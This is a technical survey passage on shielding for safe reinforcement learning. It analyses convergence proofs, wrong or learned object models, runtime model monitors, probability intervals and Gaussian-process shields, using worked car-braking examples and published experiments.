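Hunt and colleagues prove that if a learning algorithm converges to the optimal policy in the original environment, then with their random-replacement shield it converges to the safe policy with the highest reward. Their proof compares the original environment with a "wrapped" one that includes the shield. A safe policy has the same results in both, because the shield never interferes with it. Conversely, every policy in the wrapped environment behaves like some safe policy in the original, which is found by spreading the probability of all unsafe actions evenly over the safe ones. In the car example, the 60% probability of accelerating is split evenly, adding 30% each to coasting and braking. The highest reward in the wrapped environment is therefore the highest that any safe policy can earn in the original.

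That part of the proof works, but it doesn't establish the theorem. The theorem assumes that the algorithm converges in the original environment, but the agent trains in the wrapped one. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the optimal policy for the original environment meets this assumption. If that policy accelerates at 16 m, because the reward makes crashing worthwhile, the shield turns it into a random mixture of coasting and braking worth 6.5. Coasting would be worth 8, but the algorithm never learns to coast.

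Assuming that the algorithm converges in the wrapped environment, or in every MDP, fixes the problem. Hunt and colleagues seem to have this in mind, since they write in their appendix that an algorithm's existing guarantees carry over to the wrapped environment. They also claim the result for algorithms that find only a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, but their theorem and proof cover only the global optimum. Their experiments use PPO with a neural network, which cannot safely be assumed to reach the global optimum.

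Even the repaired theorem applies only to the agent and the shield together. The policy itself may still propose unsafe actions wherever doing so doesn't lower its reward, as at 12 m.

### Grid worlds and a driving task

Alshiekh and colleagues tested how shields affect learning in two grid worlds. In the 9 by 9 grid, a robot has to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. In the 15 by 9 grid, it has to visit two regions while another agent circles the centre. The robot learns with a table of values, and gets a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for each violation. The shields were based on exact models of the grids and took at most two seconds to compute.

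In some versions the robot proposed one action, and in others a ranking of three. A ranking speeds up learning because the robot can learn from every rejected proposal as well as the executed action. If all three proposals are unsafe, it gets four updates from a single step. Alshiekh and colleagues tried this with and without penalties for rejected proposals.

Only the unshielded robots ever had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, only the robot with three ranked proposals and no penalties found the best route. Robots with a single proposal or with penalties learned a worse one. But on the smaller grid, a robot with three proposals and penalties reached the top score, and penalties helped in the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues. A penalty for rejected proposals doesn't change which policy is best, so its varying effect must come from the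 learning process. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain it, and they report the rewards only as curves.

In the driving task, the car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by up to 7.5 degrees. It earns a reward for each step clockwise around the block and loses reward for driving the other way. A crash brings a penalty and a restart. The agent is a neural network that takes the car's position and heading as input and chooses among eight directions. The car's minimum turning radius is about 23 pixels, so the shield's 60-pixel warning leaves enough room to turn away from a wall. Without penalties for corrected actions, the shielded car learned faster than the unshielded one.

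The benefit varied in the other two tests. On the water tank, agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. On *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. A shield speeds up learning when avoiding danger is a large part of what the agent would otherwise have to learn. It can also slow learning, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, because unsafe states may contain information that helps the agent learn its task.

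### When the shield blocks the way

Könighofer and colleagues also measured what happens when a shield is too strict. A simulated drone had to deliver a package in a city where the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course on each move. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5%. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. The 3% and 5% shields let it fly between the buildings but slightly farther from them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than without a shield. The 0% shield forced it to fly around the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

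This drone could still take another route. If the passage between the buildings were the only route, the 0% shield would make the delivery impossible. The agent would never receive the reward for delivering the package, so it couldn't learn the task. If each step also carried a small penalty, the agent would learn only to keep those penalties down. The convergence argument would still hold, since the agent would be converging to the best policy in an environment where the goal can't be reached. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever.

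Shields are usually built from safety rules that leave out the agent's goal, so building one doesn't reveal this problem. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that also blocks any action that would make the goal unreachable, such as flying on until the battery is too low to complete the delivery. An agent that keeps trying random actions will then eventually reach the goal. If every route breaks a safety rule, no shield can satisfy both requirements, and the designer finds out before training starts. The designer must then accept more risk or build a more precise object model.

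## When the object model is wrong

A more precise object model lets a shield permit more actions, but also makes it less tolerant of modeling errors. The safety proof holds only if what happens next is among the outcomes the model allows. The person writing the model can violate this condition by entering a wrong number, such as a braking rate the car can't reach. They can also rule out something an object can do, for example by treating a parked van as fixed, or omit an object entirely, such as a cyclist, by modeling only cars.

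A model that rules out even slow movement can lead to a crash. Suppose the van's handbrake fails and it rolls towards the car at 1 m/s. When the car is moving at 10 m/s and the gap is 15 m, the shield permits coasting, because the car would still have exactly enough room to stop if the van stayed still. Half a second later, the gap is 9.5 m instead of 10 m. The shield now brakes fully, but the car is still moving at about 4 m/s when it hits the van.

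The rolling van shows up in the measurements because the gap shrinks faster than the model predicts. A cyclist missing from the symbolic state doesn't appear in them at all, so the car can hit the cyclist even if the predictions for the car and the van are exact at every step.

### Braking on a wet road

Suppose the shield's model assumes braking at 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s². The car is moving at 10 m/s, 16 m from a stationary obstacle, and the agent proposes to coast. The shield calculates that coasting needs a gap of 15 m, so it permits the action. From the next decision on, the shield brakes fully.

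| Time | Gap | Speed | Stopping distance in the model | Real stopping distance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 16 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 16.7 m | coast |
| 0.5 s | 11 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 16.7 m | brake |
| 1.0 s | 6.4 m | 8.5 m/s | 7.2 m | 12.0 m | brake |
| 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 7.0 m/s | 4.9 m | 8.2 m | brake |

The car hits the obstacle at about 5.8 m/s.

The crash was already unavoidable at the start of the table. Stopping from 10 m/s on the wet road takes 16.7 m, and the car had only 16 m. It was therefore outside the real safe set, although it was well inside the one the shield had computed. Braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed to 2 m/s.

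### Errors in the safe direction

If the designer enters 3 m/s² and the brakes achieve 5, the car merely stops too early. But a model that contains only the value 3 still breaks the proof's premise, because braking at 5 is not among its outcomes. The designer can fix this by including every rate from 3 to 5 in the model, and the proof then holds on both wet and dry roads. The safe set is the same as for 3 alone, because the weakest braking is the worst case when the obstacle ahead is fixed.

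An over-approximate model allows everything the objects can really do, along with some things they can't. The safety proof still holds, but the shield may block some safe actions. An under-approximate model leaves out something the objects can really do, and if that happens even once, the proof no longer holds.

The lost freedom is easy to calculate. These are the gaps the shield requires at 10 m/s:

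| Action | Model with 5 m/s² | Model with 3 to 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10 m | 16.7 m |
| Coast | 15 m | 21.7 m |
| Accelerate | 17.35 m | 25.4 m |

With 30 m of visible road, the car could travel at 15 m/s under the first model, but only 12 m/s under the second. If the designer also wants to cover ice, where the brakes might achieve 1 m/s², the limit drops to 7.3 m/s, even when the road is dry.

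The most cautious braking rate to assume depends on the danger. If a lorry is following closely, hard braking may cause a collision, which a model with only weak braking would miss. Modelling a range of braking rates covers the dangers of both weak and hard braking, but it can't account for a cyclist who is missing from the model.

### A cautious model in a driving simulator

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, tested shields with a deliberately cautious model in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and in the other, a car approaches pedestrians at a crossing. A more reckless version of CARLA's standard driver controlled the shielded car.

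The shields were deterministic and worst-case. For the junction, the symbolic state contained each car's distance from the crossing, in steps of 2 m up to 100 m, and its speed, in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s. That makes about 1.1 million states. Cano Córdoba overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking, setting both to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, a car in this model needs 100 m to stop, which is the entire distance the grid covers.

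The shields also accounted for observations that arrive up to 1.5 seconds late. With longer delays, they intervened earlier because the other car or the pedestrian could have moved further in the meantime. Computing a shield took between 0.8 seconds and just under three minutes.

The shields prevented every collision in tests with various starting positions and speeds, but the car occasionally entered a state in which the shield had no permitted action. Cano Córdoba attributes this to rounding. At 1 m/s, for example, a car moves half a metre per step, which a 2 m grid can't represent. If the model were a true over-approximation, the car could never reach such a state, because every state in the safe set has a permitted action. The model therefore didn't cover everything the simulator could do, and the absence of collisions is an experimental result that doesn't follow from the proof.

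The cautious numbers also didn't cover every behaviour. The model limits a pedestrian to 1 m in half a second, or 2 m/s, and a running child is faster. A later chapter of the same thesis gives pedestrians random speeds, and with its values for children, a child would exceed 2 m/s in about four out of five time steps. The model also excludes another car braking harder than 2 m/s² at the junction.

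Cano Córdoba says that the model matched reality most of the time, and calls this an imperfect solution. When objects behave in ways the model does not allow, the shield's behaviour is undefined. Cano Córdoba adds that somebody has to tune the model for each application, which makes shielding more labour-intensive. A finer grid would reduce the rounding errors, but halving the step size of all four variables at the junction would multiply the number of states by 16.

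One safeguard against a wrong object model is a second layer that doesn't use the model. In the later chapter, Cano Córdoba combined a probabilistic shield with an emergency brake that reacts only to the expected time until a collision. The test used 20 arrangements of pedestrians in a simulated car park. The emergency brake was active 19% of the time on its own and 8% of the time with the shield. The shield alone gave the smoothest ride, but the average distance to the nearest pedestrian was about 4 m in all three set-ups. The published results don't include the number of collisions, so they are better evidence about comfort than about safety.

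### Comparing each step with the model

A shield can also check its own model while the car is driving. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes two monitors. The controller monitor checks the proposed action, as any shield does. The model monitor checks whether the model allows the action taken to lead from the previous state to the new one. Fulton and Platzer consider even the best models incomplete, partly because detailed physical models are expensive to develop and often too complex to verify.

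The ModelPlex software generates both monitors from the model, along with a proof that they are correct. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes this as a rigorous way to transfer a proof about a model to a real system. The proof applies to the real system only while observations agree with the model. Hunt and colleagues point out that their method has no model monitor, unlike the 2018 method.

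On the wet road, the monitor can't detect the model's error during the first half second, because the car is coasting and water on the road doesn't affect coasting in this example. In the first braking step, the model predicts that the car will cover 4.375 m and slow to 7.5 m/s, but it covers 4.625 m and slows only to 8.5 m/s. The monitor raises the alarm at 1.0 s, when the car has 6.4 m left and needs 12 m to stop.

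*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains why the two monitors differ in this respect. The system can discard a bad control decision before it reaches the brakes or the engine, and use a fallback instead. It can detect a violation of the model only from its physical effects, which nobody can undo. An early alarm is still useful. If the car had braked once at a gap of 60 m, the monitor would have detected the weak brakes with more than 55 m left.

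After an alarm, the agent in Fulton and Platzer's 2018 method stops trying to be efficient and tries to learn a way back to states where the model is right. This can work if the road is wet only in places, but if the whole road is wet, every braking step contradicts the model and there are no such states to return to. Fulton and Platzer wrote a year later that no existing method, including this one, gave a formal guarantee once the model's assumptions had failed.

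A strict monitor can also raise too many alarms. If the model allows only a braking value of 5, the monitor flags brakes that achieve 5.1, even though stronger braking makes the car safer. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), the simulator and the model differed so much that a full model monitor would have switched the shield off in most of the state space. The researchers therefore relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was still inside the safe set.

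The relaxed check keeps the shield running but can miss the early warning. After one braking step from a gap of 60 m, the car on the wet road is 55.4 m from the obstacle, and its stopping distance under the model is 7.2 m. This puts it well inside the computed safe set, so the relaxed check raises no warning. Allowing a range of braking rates would also reduce false alarms, but it would require the larger gaps calculated above.

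### Keeping several candidate models

A designer who doesn't know whether the road will be wet can give the shield one model for each case. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof and its own two monitors. At every decision, the shield does the following:

```
choose_action(state):
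    if there was a previous step:
        remove every model that rules out the observed transition
    allowed = actions that are safe under all remaining models
    return the agent's choice from allowed
```

Suppose the shield has two candidate models: a dry-road model, in which the car brakes at exactly 5 m/s², and a wet-road model, in which it brakes at exactly 3 m/s². While both remain, the shield uses the more cautious wet-road model, so coasting at 10 m/s requires 21.7 m. One braking step from that speed rules out one model. If the car slows to 7.5 m/s, the shield discards the wet-road model, and the requirement for coasting at 10 m/s drops to 15 m. If it slows to 8.5 m/s, the shield discards the dry-road model, and the requirement stays at 21.7 m.

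Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. Observations can't refute the accurate model, so it stays in the set, and every permitted action must be safe under it. Safety then follows by induction over the agent's steps. Their definition also requires that at least one action is always safe under all remaining models. The car can meet this requirement by braking.

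The agent can eliminate wrong candidates faster by choosing actions whose results differ between the candidates. Coasting does not help, because both models predict the same speed. A second version of the algorithm favours informative actions, but only those that are safe under every remaining candidate. If such an action exists for every wrong candidate in every state, the probability that any wrong candidate remains tends to zero.

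Fulton and Platzer produce the candidate models with software that changes a model and its proof together. One change fills in an unknown braking rate, another adds a disturbance to the equations, and another makes a fixed obstacle move in a circle. Another method builds simple equations from recorded data. None of the changes they describe adds an object that the original model left out.

They compared the new method with their 2018 method on adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car in front. An unknown factor, constant within each episode, changed the effect of accelerating and braking. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the old one had 204, and it earned a much higher reward. The candidate models included the true one, which is the theorem's main assumption, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't test that assumption.

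If no candidate model is true, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose the brakes achieve 4 m/s². One braking step slows the car from 10 to 8 m/s, which contradicts both candidates, so the shield discards them both, including the 3 m/s² model that would have kept the car safe. The published algorithm then permits every action, because no model remains under which an action could be unsafe. A designer would have to add a rule for this case, such as full braking. The shield can also keep a wrong model for a long time if the agent never does anything that would show that it is wrong.

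Even when the set of models starts out complete, the shield can fail if conditions change. A car that brakes on a dry stretch permanently discards the wet-road model. If it then reaches a wet stretch at 10 m/s with a gap of 16 m, the shield permits coasting and the car crashes at 5.8 m/s, as before. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that restores the full set whenever the agent finishes one part of its task and begins the next. They tested it on a car that first crosses a junction and then has to avoid a pedestrian. This version could still lack the wet-road model if the road became wet during one part of the task.

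### Narrowing down an unknown number

Candidate models work better when the uncertainty is between a few possibilities than when it is about a quantity that can take any value. Feng and colleagues leave such a quantity as an unknown in the proof and give the shield a bound on it. The shield starts with a cautious bound and tightens it as measurements come in.

Suppose the designer knows that the car brakes at 3 m/s² or more, and a sensor measures the actual rate with random errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\bar b$ is the average of $n$ independent measurements, the braking rate is at least

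$$\bar b-\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}$$

with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For an error probability $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, $z_\varepsilon$ is about 4.75. Let $\sigma$ be 0.5 m/s² and the true rate 5 m/s². A single measurement of 5 gives a bound of only 2.6, which is worse than the starting bound, so the shield keeps 3. If 25 measurements average 5, the bound rises to about 4.5, and the gap required for coasting at 10 m/s falls from 21.7 m to about 16 m.

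Every such calculation can go wrong, so the shield has a safety budget, a limit on the total probability of error. Each new bound uses part of this budget. When none is left, the bounds stop improving but still apply. The agent can choose how many measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could keep the five highest of 25 measurements and get a bound that is far too optimistic. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later decision.

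The unknown can also vary from place to place. In one example, a train travels on a track whose slope the shield doesn't know, and the designer supplies a limit on how quickly the effect of the slope can change per metre. A measurement then gives information about the track nearby, but less as the distance grows. The same idea would work for a road that gradually becomes wetter, but a sudden puddle would break the assumption. If the braking rate can fall by at most 0.05 m/s² per metre, a lower bound of 4.5 m/s² at one point drops to 3.5 m/s² after 20 m.

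Feng and colleagues prove that with a budget of $\varepsilon$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the environment fits the model for some value of the unknowns, the sensor errors have the assumed distribution, and the starting bounds are correct. They tested the method on four simulated tasks. The table shows average rewards after training and how many times unshielded agents crashed during training.

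| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, fixed bounds | Reward, improving bounds | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 110.7 |
| Train on irregular tracks | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 102.7 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 325.7 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987.0 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash. The improving bounds recovered most of the reward lost under the fixed bounds, and on the bridge task the agent learned with the improving bounds but not with the fixed ones. In the aircraft task, the unknown is the intruder's behaviour rather than a number. The shield treats the intruder as an adversary until observations show that it follows the standard collision-avoidance rules, and then permits gentler manoeuvres.

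The simulated environments all met the conditions of the theorem, so the lack of crashes follows from the proof. The method also takes skilled work. The four shields required 32 proofs, and software could complete 27 of them with little or no help. According to Feng and colleagues, an experienced user can finish each of the other five in under an hour.

The measurements can't correct a starting bound that is wrong. If the car with an assumed minimum braking rate of 3 m/s² drives onto ice and brakes at 1 m/s², the readings produce a bound below 3. The algorithm accepts a new bound only if it is tighter than the old one, so it discards this one and keeps 3. The shield has no model monitor to flag the mismatch.

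## Learning the object model from measured states

People wrote the equations for the models discussed so far by hand and left a few values unspecified. Some motions, such as a robot's leg pushing off soft ground, are too complicated for that. If sensors measure positions and speeds, software can instead fit an object model to the recorded measurements.

A fitted model can predict accidents that have never happened. Suppose nobody knows how hard the car brakes. Engineers can measure its braking rate in twenty stops on an empty airfield and use it to calculate the stopping distance from any speed. The shield can then determine when a crash becomes unavoidable.

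Measurements are hard to get because a shield needs an object model before the agent starts exploring, but the data for that model comes from exploration. The airfield avoids this problem because nothing the car does there is dangerous. A walking robot has no equivalent place to collect data, since it can fall over anywhere, including during the steps used to learn how it falls.

An extremely cautious shield can also prevent the model from improving. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how such a shield blocks actions that haven't been tried often enough to judge, along with those known to be risky. The agent then never collects the data that would show a harmless action is safe.

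To get training data before the model is reliable enough for shielding, designers can start the agent in a region they already know to be safe, give it a trusted backup policy, use recorded data, or accept some violations early in training. Choosing a safe region or a backup policy requires some knowledge of the motion that the model has yet to learn. Unless the recorded data come from a simulator, using them shifts the risk to whoever made the recordings.

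### Automata built from recordings

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) start their shield without a model, accept early violations and try to prevent similar ones later. One of their examples is a version of the 100-litre water tank in which the agent controls the valve and can observe the inflow but not set it.

The software records each run as a sequence of inputs and outputs. For the tank, an input is the valve setting and the amounts of water flowing in and out, and the output is "low", "safe" or "high". The software arranges these sequences in a tree, where each node stands for one history. It then merges nodes that seem to behave alike, which turns the tree into a finite automaton. This automaton is the object model in the safety game described earlier. The software rebuilds the automaton and the shield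 regularly during training.

Merging lets the shield block an action in situations where the agent has never tried it. Suppose that in one run the agent opens the valve at the start and the tank overflows two steps later. In another run, the agent first keeps the valve closed for one step, and nobody draws water during that step. The water level hasn't changed, so if the algorithm merges this node with the starting node, the shield blocks opening the valve here too.

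A wrong merge can block a safe action. The standard algorithm, RPNI, merges two nodes unless the recordings contradict the merge. Early in training, there are few recordings to contradict a wrong merge, and Waga and colleagues found that RPNI often classified safe actions as unsafe. Their version merges nodes only if a long stretch of recorded behaviour supports the merge. They also allow every action for which the automaton has no data, because otherwise the agent could not explore.

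The first accident of each kind can therefore still happen. In Waga and colleagues' experiments, training with a shield led to significantly fewer undesired events than training without one, and often to a better final controller. The method also assumes that the recorded inputs fully determine the output. If the inflow sensor failed, the same recorded inputs could lead to a safe level one day and an overflow the next, and no automaton of this type could fit both recordings.

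### What 100 safe trials prove

The automaton specifies which outcomes are possible but not how often each occurs. A shield that accepts a small risk needs their probabilities and has to estimate them from trials.

Suppose a robot has taken an action 100 times without falling. The obvious estimate of the risk is zero. But a robot that falls 1% of the time would also get through 100 trials without a fall in 37% of cases. The 95% upper bound is the risk $p$ at which 100 safe trials in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

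$$(1-p)^{100}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 3\%.$$

After $n$ safe trials the bound is about $3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 safe trials to show that the risk is below 0.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this calculation to any number of falls and also gives a lower bound. It divides the 5% between the two ends, so its upper bound after 100 safe trials is 3.6%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser formula, gives 13.6% for the same data.

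A model contains many probabilities, and the proof holds only if all of them lie within their intervals. For 95% confidence that 1,000 intervals are all correct, each may have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong. The upper bound after 100 safe trials then rises to 10%, and it takes about 350 trials of each action to bring it back to 3%.

To turn the intervals into a safe set, the shield repeats the earlier risk calculation but assumes the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

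$$V_k(s)=\min_a\ \max_{P\in I(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $I(s,a)$ contains every set of probabilities that fits the intervals for action $a$ in state $s$. On the slope above the lava, the robot slides with probability 10%. Suppose it doesn't know this, has tried every move in every slippery row 100 times, and slid in 10 of each 100 trials. The interval for sliding then runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. After 1,000 trials with 100 slides, it runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. These are the resulting risks in row 3:

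| Move in row 3 | Real risk | Worst case, 100 trials | Worst case, 1,000 trials | Best case, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.12% | 0.77% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
| Walk along | 0.23% | 1.41% | 0.42% | 0.03% |
| Step down | 1.22% | 4.37% | 1.84% | 0.26% |

With a limit of 1%, a shield that uses the worst case after 100 trials allows only climbing. After 1,000 trials it also allows walking along the row, so it allows the same moves as a shield that uses the real probabilities. An optimistic shield, which uses the best case, allows all three moves after 100 trials, including stepping down, which actually exceeds the limit.

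### Proofs for robust shields

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Clopper–Pearson intervals to limit the risk of a whole run. Their shield gives the agent a violation budget, which starts at the total risk the designer accepts. With each action, the agent also decides how much budget $y'(s')$ it wants to have in each possible next state $s'$. If the current budget is $y$, the shield allows an action only if

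$$\max_{P\in I(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,y'(s')\ \le\ y.$$

The budget for each next state must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state in the worst case. If the agent chooses its actions at random, the condition applies to the average over those actions.

This budget resolves the conflict in Heck and colleagues' coin-toss example, where a robot could use the lava door in one of two rooms but not in both. With a limit of 50%, the robot has to divide its budget between the rooms before the toss. If it assigns 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, the shield blocks the lava door only in the right room. However, the agent has to plan its budget as well as its actions, so the shield can't simply filter an ordinary agent's proposals.

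Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the real probabilities lie in the intervals, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit. They also prove that for every policy that is safe in the worst case, the shield permits one that earns nearly as much reward, provided that the lowest achievable risk at the start is strictly below the limit. As the intervals shrink, this second result extends to the real environment.

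No number of trials can show that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must supply either a list of possible outcomes or a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur. If that minimum is 1%, the robot needs 368 trials with the same result before a 95% interval rules out a different result.

The experiments used a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pac-Man*, each in two variants. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and computed intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level. When a robust shield could be built, it met that level in the tests, and its reward rose with the number of samples. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small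 and moderate sample sizes.

Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, and 15 safe episodes are still compatible with a failure rate of 18%, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shield than the tests are. The samples came from a simulator in which the agent could try every action in every state without consequences. The method therefore avoids the exploration difficulty only where such a simulator exists.

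### Recomputing the shield during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* addresses the same problem without a simulator that can start from any state. The designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent counts the transitions it observes as it explores, and every 1,000 episodes the software recalculates the intervals and the shield. By default, the shield uses worst-case probabilities, a horizon of 100 steps and a risk limit of 5%.

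To escape from an overcautious shield, the agent ignores it and takes a random action 5% of the time, or about five times in a 100-step episode. When the researchers restricted the random actions to those the shield permitted, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the five test environments, this kept the agent from discovering better routes.

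One environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes and earned a reward of 30.4. A shield with the exact probabilities reduced these figures to 4.5% and 19.9. With the learned shield, 3.9% of episodes were unsafe but the reward was only 8.3, so using learned probabilities instead of exact ones reduced the reward by more than half.

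A more cautious shield didn't always make the agent safer. In a test where an aircraft had to keep its distance from another, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% limit. The agent had found a mediocre route early and flown it often, so the intervals along it were narrow. Less familiar routes had wide intervals and looked riskier, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre one. Most of the time no action met the limit, so the shield fell back on the actions it rated closest to the safest.

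The horizon also affected safety. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, which it must then follow for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, but none were unsafe with a horizon of 100 steps. Updating the shield more often had mixed effects. In a task where an ant has to get around a predator, updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5% to 9.7%.

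### Continuous motion with Gaussian processes

A car's speed can take any value, so the shield can't count outcomes separately for every state. It has to assume that similar situations have similar outcomes. A Gaussian process does this by predicting each outcome from those recorded in similar situations. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the recorded data.

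Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, use such predictions to build a transition system with probability intervals. They start from recorded single steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A neural network learns which features make two situations similar, and a Gaussian process uses those features to predict the next state. The prediction $\mu(x)$ differs from the true motion $f(x,a)$ by at most

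$$\sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(x)}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\sigma(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, while $\gamma$ and $\lambda(x)$ come from the data and a known limit on the random disturbances. $B$ limits how irregular the true motion can be. A finite set of measurements can't establish $B$, because the motion could always do something unexpected between two measured points. The designer has to supply it.

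The next step divides the state space into cells. One cell might contain all states in which the car has a gap of 10 to 11 m and a speed of 8 to 8.5 m/s. After half a second of braking at 5 m/s², the gap is between 6.375 and 7.625 m and the speed is between 5.5 and 6 m/s. If the prediction can be off by 0.1 in each quantity, the car may end up in any of six neighbouring cells, and the shield has to allow for the worst of them. More data reduces this error, but a finer grid is needed to reduce the spread that comes from the size of the cell.

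Reed and Lahijanian then remove every action whose worst-case risk exceeds the limit. They prove that the remaining policies are safe in the real, continuous system over an unlimited time, provided that disturbances have a maximum size. If disturbances follow a normal distribution, they will eventually exceed any given size, so the probability of staying within a bounded region forever is zero. They tested the method on several systems, including a spacecraft with six state variables in a flight-approved simulator.

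One suggestion is to learn the object model from the same data that trained the agent. But if the agent trained on real hardware without a shield, the shield will be ready too late to prevent accidents during that training.

### A trusted backup policy

With a trusted backup policy, the shield can be active while the agent is still learning the model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Bastani's emergency-stop check but replaces the exact equations with Gaussian processes, one for each state variable. The designer supplies a backup policy and an invariant set, a region that the backup policy never leaves. The agent starts inside this region.

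To check an action, the shield predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the next state, then further ellipsoids for up to $N$ steps under the backup policy. The action passes if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies entirely within the invariant set. Where the model has little data, the ellipsoids are large and the check usually fails, so the agent can reach new states only as the model improves. The agent's policy trains on short simulated runs inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage.

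As in *RECREG*, the safety theorem adds up a small allowance for failure at each step. It assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that their errors stay within their predicted uncertainty. They weren't early in training, and Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations, which they show only as curves.

The proof also treats the ellipsoids as more reliable than they are. For an allowance of one in 10,000, their radius is about 3.7 standard deviations, which is correct for a single variable. With four variables, as in the cart-pole task, the ellipsoid contains only 99.2% of the probability instead of 99.99%. The chance of leaving an ellipsoid also adds up over the steps of the recovery. To cover 20 steps with four variables, the radius would need to be about 5.5 standard deviations, which would make the shield more cautious. The paper gives the allowance as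 $10^{-5}$, but most of its printed safety bounds fit $10^{-4}$.

The table compares rewards at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Bastani's method and that of Banerjee and colleagues were given the exact equations and faced no disturbances. The last column shows Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits average cost, with the share of safe episodes in brackets. All three shields were safe in every test.

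| Task | Learned model | Exact model, Bastani | Exact model, Banerjee and colleagues | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (99.5%) |
| Cart-pole, rewarded for moving | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (98.0%) |
| Point steering around two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (92.4%) |
| Hopping robot | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1005 (97.6%) |

The differences between the shields are uncertain in several tasks because the runs varied widely. Still, the results suggest that a learned model can work about as well as an exact one if the backup policy is good.

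With the hopping robot, the shield overrode the agent at every step, and the robot earned its 1,000 points for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The invariant set was tiny compared with the robot's range of movement, so the shield classified almost every other state as unrecoverable. No one proved that this set was invariant. Goodall and Belardinelli tested each candidate set with 256 simulated runs, and even if all 256 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

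The backup policies came from the equations of the simulated environments, simplified around a resting point. Preparing the shield required these equations, but running it did not. For a real robot, an engineer would need at least a good model of how the robot behaves near its resting point.

The checks are also slow. With 1,000 recorded steps and a recovery of 20 steps, one check for the cart-pole took 1.65 seconds, more than three times the interval between the car's decisions. Sampling 5,000 possible futures took 35.6 seconds. The learned model covers only the agent's own motion. The method can handle moving obstacles if the designer knows how they move, but Goodall and Belardinelli leave the problem of learning those movements open.

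### Predicting risk without a model

A safety critic skips the object model altogether. It is a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the agent will later reach an unsafe state. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, training moves the estimate $C(s,a)$ towards

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s' \text{ is unsafe,}\\ C(s',a') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

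where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The shield blocks an action if the estimate is too high. This saves a great deal of work, because nobody has to divide the state space into cells or simulate an emergency stop. One pass through the network replaces the whole search.

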